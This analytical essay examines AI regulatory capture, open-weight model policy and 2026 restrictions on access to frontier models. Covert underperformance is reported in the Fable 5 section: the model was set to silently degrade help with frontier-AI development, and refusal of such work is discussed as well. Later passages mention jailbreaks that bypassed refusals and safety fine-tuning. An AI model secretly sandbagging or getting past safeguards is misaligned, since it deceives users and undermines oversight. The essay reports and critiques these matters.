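| Federal preemption of state law | Asked for it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules; wanted a federal standard | Asked for it | Supported | Supported |
| Massachusetts bills, 2026 | Endorsed the milder version | Endorsed the stricter version | — | — | — |

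SB 1047 is the strongest evidence against the simple charge that large AI developers generally want regulation to protect them from competitors. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, as did a16z. Salop and Scheffman's theory explains the large developers' opposition better than Stigler's does, because the bill would have raised their costs and left most small developers alone. Their opposition therefore doesn't prove that they would also oppose a rule that raised their rivals' costs.

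OpenAI's record on licensing supports the same conclusion. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licence, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The political climate and OpenAI's interests had both changed, but a company with a long-term plan to use a licensing agency to protect itself from competitors would not have said this.

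Anthropic fits the charge better than the others because it has repeatedly supported binding rules. It already published a safety framework and tested its models, so SB 53 cost it little. The law's revenue threshold would have kept any advantage over start-ups small. Anthropic might have gained a larger advantage over other large developers that had been less careful. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish their own frameworks, so Anthropic would have had little cost advantage over them if they kept their word.

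Some of Anthropic's requests would also have weakened the rules. It asked California to drop SB 1047's new oversight agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. One would expect the same objection from a critic who thinks regulation protects incumbents. But Anthropic gave up nothing by raising it, so it is only modest evidence of good faith.

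Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed again in Massachusetts, where they endorsed different versions of legislation. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The version OpenAI endorsed some weeks later had none of these provisions. Anthropic would also have to pay for the tests, so it would gain only if they cost its rivals more.

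A company's self-interest is easier to see when the rule it supports would mainly bind others. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield American developers from state AI laws. In the same submission it recommended that allied countries ban Chinese-made chips and models that posed security risks. The security concern may be sound, but together the two proposals would have reduced OpenAI's legal duties and its competition from China. OpenAI and Anthropic have since warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which neither company depends on for revenue.

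Supporters of open models have also sought uneven rules. One European expert told Wei and colleagues about attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute thresholds. A wide exemption lowers compliance costs for Meta or Mistral but not for closed competitors, which has the same competitive effect as raising the closed competitors' costs.

Economists can also use share prices to test who gains from a rule. If investors expect a rule to protect a company, its shares should rise relative to the market when the rule becomes more likely. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick used this method in 1982 and found that some American textile companies gained value from strict limits on cotton dust, though other economists later disputed the result.

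Measuring a law's effect on companies through their share prices works poorly for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Alphabet, Google's parent, was then worth about $2 trillion, so even a $1 billion gain from the law would have moved its share price by only 0.05%, far less than it moves on an ordinary day. The same problem applies to Meta, because most of its value comes from advertising.

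### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions pledges of tens of millions of dollars from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to promote "industry-friendly policies". The money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by a16z and Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs and had committed about $65 million by February 2026.

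That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these early figures, the opposing committees with money from a16z, Brockman and Meta had more than nine times that amount, though later donations may have changed the ratio.

These sums are easier to reconcile with a split among the leading companies and their investors than with the idea that the industry as a whole is buying regulation. Most of their money went to opponents of strict state laws. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, though his fortune depends heavily on the company. Anthropic's gift also deserves scrutiny, because a company that pays to elect sympathetic legislators may later ask them for something that serves the public less than a safety test would.

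a16z describes its political programme differently. In a16z's *The Precautionary Empire*, the firm says that it built the programme so that new entrepreneurs could compete without getting shut out. It certainly invests in many start-ups. It has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests do not lie only with small companies.

### Capture by blocking rules

An industry can capture policy by blocking a rule as well as by obtaining one. Suppose a safety test would cost developers $50 million a year and spare the public $500 million a year in damage. If developers persuade the legislature to drop the test, they save a tenth of what the public loses. This outcome meets the definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use, even though it harms no rival and may create no barrier to competition.

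Most of the influence Birhane and colleagues describe is of this kind. They drew up a list of 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate and evading or contesting existing laws, and the arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The articles came from the periods around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international summits, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the work.

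The counts cover only what journalists reported at those moments, so they can't show how common capture is. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure this. They also treat some familiar political arguments as signs of capture, although a person with no financial stake can sincerely believe that a rule would stifle innovation. Andreessen made the same mistake about people who warn of AI's dangers when he wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grant to encourage fear of AI is probably a bootlegger, a standard that would apply equally to a venture capitalist whose returns depend on AI companies.

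The attempt to ban state AI laws shows why opponents of regulation need the same scrutiny as its supporters. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, with no federal safety standard to replace them. Start-ups had a legitimate reason to want uniform law, but the largest developers would have gained as well, since they were the companies that the frontier bills in California and New York covered. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

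In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the power of large companies. He argues that legislators should rarely write special laws for new technologies, because companies like Google and Facebook have so much to gain from shaping them while each citizen loses little. He would rely instead on general law, such as the rules on fraud and liability for harm, which judges adapt case by case. This would leave lobbyists fewer statutes to influence. However, the same imbalance lets large companies block statutes that the public needs. It also affects the courts, because a large company can afford a much longer lawsuit than most of the people it might harm.

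## Limits on open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models attract both critiques. A start-up, or a ministry in a country with no AI lab of its own, can download a model that someone else paid to train. A rule that stops developers from publishing weights takes this option away from both.

### What open weights save and whom they cost

A company that starts from a downloaded model pays only for the computers that run it and for any further training. Harvey, a well-funded start-up that sells AI to lawyers, built its legal model Tenet on Kimi K3, according to a Benzinga story carried by Webull. Users also keep their copy whatever the developer does later. Even Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) predicted in *Import AI 465* that releasing K3's weights would drive "a boom in entrepreneurship" and give more "sovereign intelligence" to anyone able to run the model, along with "unknown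 unknowns".

Open weights are not always free of charge. Willison (2026) noted that when Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Under the licence, a business that sells such access and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, so Moonshot can earn money from the model even though its weights are public. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot also had too few computers to serve everyone and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch.

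The saving matters even more to poorer countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count of the cloud regions where companies rent out AI chips. China and the United States had 49 and the rest of the world had 52. A government without these chips can't train a large model, but it can adapt a small one to local needs on ordinary servers. K3 is too big for that. Its 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits each, more than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold. Limits that apply only to the largest models would therefore leave governments mostly free to adapt small ones, although developers often use large open models to improve small models.

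Free models can also take revenue from frontier companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in AI. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion on a model and earns $300 million a month from it until a free equivalent arrives and takes all its customers. The developer profits by $600 million if that happens after six months, but loses $300 million if it happens after three.

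Stout replies that free substitutes rarely take the whole market. Linux copied much of what Windows does, yet it became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money on other products. If customers still pay for the best model after a free one catches up, the developer in the example may recover its costs. But a rule that delayed the free model by a month would be worth up to $300 million to the leader. That month would also give hospitals and banks more time to prepare for what the free model can do, so the same delay can improve safety and protect the leader from competition.

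### Duties that a released model cannot meet

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over how people use them. The table compares what each kind of developer can do.

| Duty | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Possible | Possible |
| Test the model before release | Possible | Possible, but the tests must allow for users who remove the safeguards |
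| Monitor users | Can screen every request | Can't see what happens on other people's computers |
| Cut off a dangerous user | Can close the account | Impossible |
| Repair a weak safeguard | Can update the model for everyone | Can publish a better version, but the old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Impossible |

Suppose a law requires every developer to cut off a user within 24 hours of learning that the user is planning an attack. OpenAI can close the user's account. Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, can't cut off someone running a copy on their own machine, so it could comply only by never publishing the weights. The law would in effect ban open-weight releases, even though it applies equally to every developer and doesn't mention open weights.

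Critics read an early version of California's SB 1047 as requiring developers to be able to shut down copies of their models that other people had downloaded. The bill's drafters then limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

David Sacks raised the same concern in August 2026. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Sacks called such a body a "Trojan horse" and warned that regulators could hold open and closed models to the same safety standards despite their technical differences, according to Benzinga (2026).

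He is right about duties that apply after release, but the argument is weaker for testing. A fair test measures what people could do with the model once they have it. For open weights, this includes what they could do after removing the safeguards, which is easy. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusals. Gomes points out that closed models have a similar weakness. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit and close their accounts.

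An open model may therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes, because releasing it openly is more dangerous. But if a model can do little harm even without safeguards, a duty to monitor users or withdraw the model would ban its open release while protecting almost nobody.

Companies that host open models could meet some of the duties. The seven sellers of K3 could screen requests and close accounts, and Stout favours regulating hosts like these. Regulating them would work fairly well for K3, because few people own enough hardware to run it. But an attacker could rent bare servers, whose owner doesn't see what the model is doing, or run a smaller model at home.

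### July 2026

The argument over open models began before Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16. On July 12, Lambert predicted that the government would soon ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot's technical report put K3 slightly behind both overall.

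Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American policy, including the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He argued that Chinese developers would not follow such rules. His worry is reasonable if a rule slows only American companies, but deregulating American labs wouldn't prevent a Chinese release either.

On July 17 Ball posted his observations on K3 (reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). He guessed that the Trump administration would eventually realize that its "best strategy" was to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models. He thought agencies could do this without a ban by issuing soft law, or nonbinding official guidance. His example was a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible back doors in Chinese models. Such a warning "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, because regulated companies would back off anyway.

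Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer. Ball replied that he had not been proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" as a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, joined in with personal insults while disputing Ball's remark that agencies that had blocked Chinese AI for their own staff had already sent regulated companies a message.

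Ball's post reads more like a forecast than a lobbying plan, although the phrase "best strategy" made Sacks's reading understandable. In the same post, Ball wrote that he might be fine with open release of models as risky as K3, which would be odd if he wanted to use fear of K3 to protect OpenAI. The policy he described is harder to defend. If K3 makes the world only "a bit more dangerous", as he thought, a poorly justified warning about it would do little for safety and would drive customers to K3's competitors. Stout calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof. A company can challenge a ban in court much more easily than a rumour in a bulletin.

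The administration was already considering stronger measures. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described earlier plans to add Chinese labs to the Entity List, and to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who favoured light regulation had blocked these plans, but some of them had since left. An anonymous source close to the administration said that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs, which weakens the claim as evidence about motive.

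On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, but he also defended legitimate distillation and open models. Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. The next day British and American government testers reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). K3's coding scores had been a poor guide to how dangerous it was.

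OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful open models. Amodei stressed that developers lose control of a model once it is released. OpenAI wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on July 24. They argued that open models increase competition and give customers more control, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and had the most to gain from a crackdown.

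Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. By August 2 it had 235 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic. The late signatures are weak evidence against the idea that the closed labs all wanted open models banned. Nvidia and its co-signatories never mentioned China in the letter, so a company could sign it and still support action against Moonshot.

Amodei replied on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated banning such models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models.

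Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics acknowledged, but two of his three measures would slow the Chinese labs that publish the best open models. The third could become a ban on publishing a particular model if a failed test blocks its release. Amodei accepted that tests should decide whether open models carry extra risk, and that China would have to take part for the tests to be effective.

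### From August to December

In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework. Closed developers could submit their models for government review, while the framework could not be read as restricting open models already released. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". On this point the closed labs got the heavier burden, the opposite of what the moat critique predicts.

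By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Restrictions on government purchasing and the labs' technical defences were partly serving the same purpose.

Developers elsewhere kept publishing weights. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. If American start-ups lose access to Chinese models, these releases give them more choice than they had in July, when Axios described powerful American alternatives as limited at best.

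On November 19 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at stopping distillation. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the United States may slow the supply of open models without restricting open weights. The delay would also affect start-ups that build on Kimi or GLM because, as Lambert notes, their products depend on continued improvement in the underlying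 models.

### How much danger a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds to what is already possible. If criminals would do $1 billion of damage a year with the tools they already have, and $1.1 billion with a new model, the model's marginal risk is $100 million a year. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers judge open models by their marginal risk, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

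The standard is weak when harm accumulates over successive releases. If ten models in a row each add $100 million to annual damage, each looks tolerable compared with the one before, but together they double the total. Regulators therefore also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as what criminals could do in 2023.

People also misuse closed models, so what is already possible depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed by an average of four months on its overall index from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, when Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. In the summer, AISI estimated a lag of about four months on narrow hacking tasks and up to seven on longer simulated attacks, down from six to ten months through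 most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their numbers don't show that the gap widened after the summer.

The overall figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. It also mentions that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly and make the gap look too large.

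The clearest report of real misuse came on November 24, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks using AI. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. It also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

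By this account, open models make familiar attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent. That is a real marginal risk, since a criminal who can make ten times as many attempts will succeed more often. But the NCSC did not separate the effect of open models from that of the resellers. If open models disappeared, some attackers would buy stolen access instead, which a lab can at least cut off when it finds the account.

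In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this danger by sending out fixes faster, and it would need to do so even without open models, because attackers could use closed models on the same fixes.

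### Defenders, researchers and foreign copies

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

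Both are partly right. A large company with access to the best closed model has little need for an open-weight model that trails it by six months. A small hospital may not have that access, and Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. But the hospital also needs staff who can install the defences, and publishing weights doesn't provide those staff. The benefit to researchers is less disputed. Some safety experiments, including work by AISI's own staff, require direct access to the weights.

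The balance probably favours attack over defence more strongly in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. Open access to the same model can't shorten vaccine trials or factory construction much.

Opponents of a ban also argue that one country can't stop misuse alone. Lambert says a bad actor can easily use a model that is illegal in the United States if it remains available in China. Existing law might not stop Americans from downloading it either. According to Stout, putting a company on the Entity List does not prevent anyone from downloading its published weights, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials.

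This argument is decisive against a ban on using models that are already public, but only partly successful against limits on new releases. Suppose a model able to help make a dangerous virus would cause expected harm of $1 billion a month until a vaccine is ready in three years. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another adds no expected harm. If a foreign lab will publish one in six months anyway, publishing now adds $6 billion. If nobody else will publish one before the vaccine is ready, publishing now adds $36 billion.

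A national limit can gain time when the country's own labs are about to publish something that no other lab has published. The United States was rarely in that position in 2026, because most of the best open models were Chinese. Every lab can also claim that a competitor would publish anyway, and the claim becomes true if enough labs act on it. Lambert and Amodei disagree about nearly everything else discussed here, but both think an effective limit would need international agreement.

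### Which limits are hardest to defend

The moat critique is strongest against a rule that bars American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a rule removes competitors from the market but leaves the weights available to criminals. Official warnings issued without evidence have the same flaw and are harder to challenge. A narrow restriction on government use, or a warning based on a specific back door found by testers, is easier to defend.

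If duties to monitor users or withdraw models apply to every large model, they ban open release even of harmless ones. The ladder critic can also object, because a poor country can't replace a free model with one it trains itself.

Mandatory tests that apply only to the most capable models are much easier to justify. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market depend on tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, regardless of where a model was developed. A foreign lab could ignore the tests and release its model anyway, but it would lose American customers, and hosts would know which models had failed.

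The safety case for a limit becomes strong when a model with its safeguards removed would let non-experts do severe harm that they couldn't do with existing tools, and when a defence would take longer to build than an equivalent model would take to become public anyway. In much of cybersecurity, six months is long enough to fix many known weaknesses, so a short delay may be enough. That is far too short to build defences against a pandemic, so a model that could help start one justifies a stricter limit at a lower level of capability.

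The NCSC's finding suggests that the open models attackers were using in the autumn of 2026 had not reached this level in cybersecurity, but that could change soon. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model of similar ability would have been due in October or November, although AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open developers will match those jumps.

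## Who may use the strongest models

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can choose its customers, and a government can overrule the choice. Those refused access remain free to build their own models. But a bank or ministry without access to the best model may have weaker defences than one with access. Being refused access may also make it harder to build a model, because engineers increasingly use existing models to build new ones.

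### Purpose, nationality and competition

Suppose an engineer at a French AI start-up asks an American model to find security flaws in her company's software. The provider might refuse because the request looks like preparation for hacking, because she is French, or because her employer trains competing models.

A provider that refuses requests because of their purpose targets the harm directly. It treats American and French criminals equally, and it loses sales by refusing. However, defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, so the provider has to turn defenders away or vet them one by one. Vetting can distort the market, because customers who pass get a tool that their competitors lack.

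Refusing users by nationality can keep a tool from a foreign intelligence service, unless its agents use false identities. It does not stop domestic criminals, and it shuts out many harmless foreigners. It can also hurt the provider, since foreign customers will look for another supplier.

A provider that refuses to let competitors use its models might slow a careless lab that would otherwise build something dangerous. But the refusal also slows careful labs, and it protects the provider's sales whether or not it makes anyone safer. The provider therefore needs better evidence of a safety benefit to refuse competitors than to refuse hackers.

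### The Mythos preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

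The safety reason is credible, since Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release. But a small security firm that competes with CrowdStrike had to do without the model. All eleven launch partners were American, and a ladder critic could fairly quote Anthropic's statement in the announcement that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organizations whose software, if attacked, would cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours large suppliers, because few start-ups have software that 100 million people depend on. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access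 to security professionals who apply and qualify, which should help smaller firms more than the June expansion did.

### What Fable 5 would not do

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a request seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

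A fourth limit appeared only in the system card, a technical report of more than 300 pages. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, for instance with the software for large training runs, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling them. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the original wording reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). AI researchers protested that they could no longer tell an ordinary bad answer from a deliberately weakened one.

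Anthropic changed the policy within two days, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Fable still doesn't answer such requests, which now go openly to Opus 4.8.

In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It argues that the ban on competing models in its terms of service is not enough, because the least scrupulous developers are the most willing to break it.

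Andrew Ng, who in 2023 had accused large companies of exploiting fear, did not believe this. Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic had used "safety" arguments "to hinder potential competitors". He accepted that the limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed justified. But he argued that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the transformer paper from his former team at Google. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. According to Futurism, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told Wired that Anthropic seemed to be saying it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

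Ng is right that the limit favoured Anthropic, whose own staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. The size of the advantage is less clear. According to the system card, the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. If so, competitors may have lost little by having to use Opus 4.8, but a careless lab would also have gained little from Fable, so the limit's safety benefit was probably small too.

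The evidence on Anthropic's motive is mixed. If it worried only about labs with weak safeguards, it could have offered access to labs with strong ones. It planned vetted access for cybersecurity and biology, but its launch post mentions none for AI development. The secrecy may have been for security, since attackers can learn from visible refusals how to get past the classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers this defence but also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its refusals in cybersecurity, where misuse seems more serious. On the other hand, a company that wanted only to sabotage competitors would hardly have described the method in a public document.

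### The directive of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

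Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The administration said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything under that standard. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

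Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings to counter it.

The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet he applied the licence requirement to foreigners everywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown called this unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed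 the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick's order was poorly matched to the danger. If Amazon's technique had unlocked a serious hacking tool, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, but the order didn't restrict Americans' access. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from its foreign customers.

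On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organizations, while Anthropic continued to discuss its foreign partners with the government.

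### Government access before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

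After June 12, companies had good reason to doubt they could safely decline. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. When the controls on its own models ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and computing power for their research. Anthropic had already cooperated on testing for nearly two years, so the promises were not entirely a result of pressure. A small developer would find such promises much harder to match.

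The choice of partners also matters to companies that only use AI. If officials and a developer give one bank access to a model a month before its competitors, that bank can repair its software first. The final scheme was unpublished, so outsiders could not check how it treated such cases.

David Sacks objected that restricting access departed from Trump's pro-innovation strategy. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Both complaints were about a burden on the leading American labs, whose Chinese competitors did not have to wait for Washington.

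### How other governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said the episode showed the UK needed its own advanced AI (Tom's Hardware). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, warned against relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight (Fortune, 2026).

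European governments mostly kept asking for access. On June 17 President Emmanuel Macron led talks at the G7 summit in Evian on supplying advanced models through trusted partners, and met Amodei and Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Macron argued that Europe should not have to do without tools that protect its critical infrastructure (Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*). Two weeks later the European Commission was still seeking Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

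Europe's own supply depends heavily on Mistral, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion when the models became unavailable. Fortune reported the talks only four days after the directive, so they had probably begun before it.

India had more reason than most to feel excluded. Its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge posed by Mythos "unprecedented" in May, when American enterprises had nearly all the access to it (TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*). On June 25, the Indian government said the United States would not abruptly cut off India's access to advanced AI, according to a Times of India report listed in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

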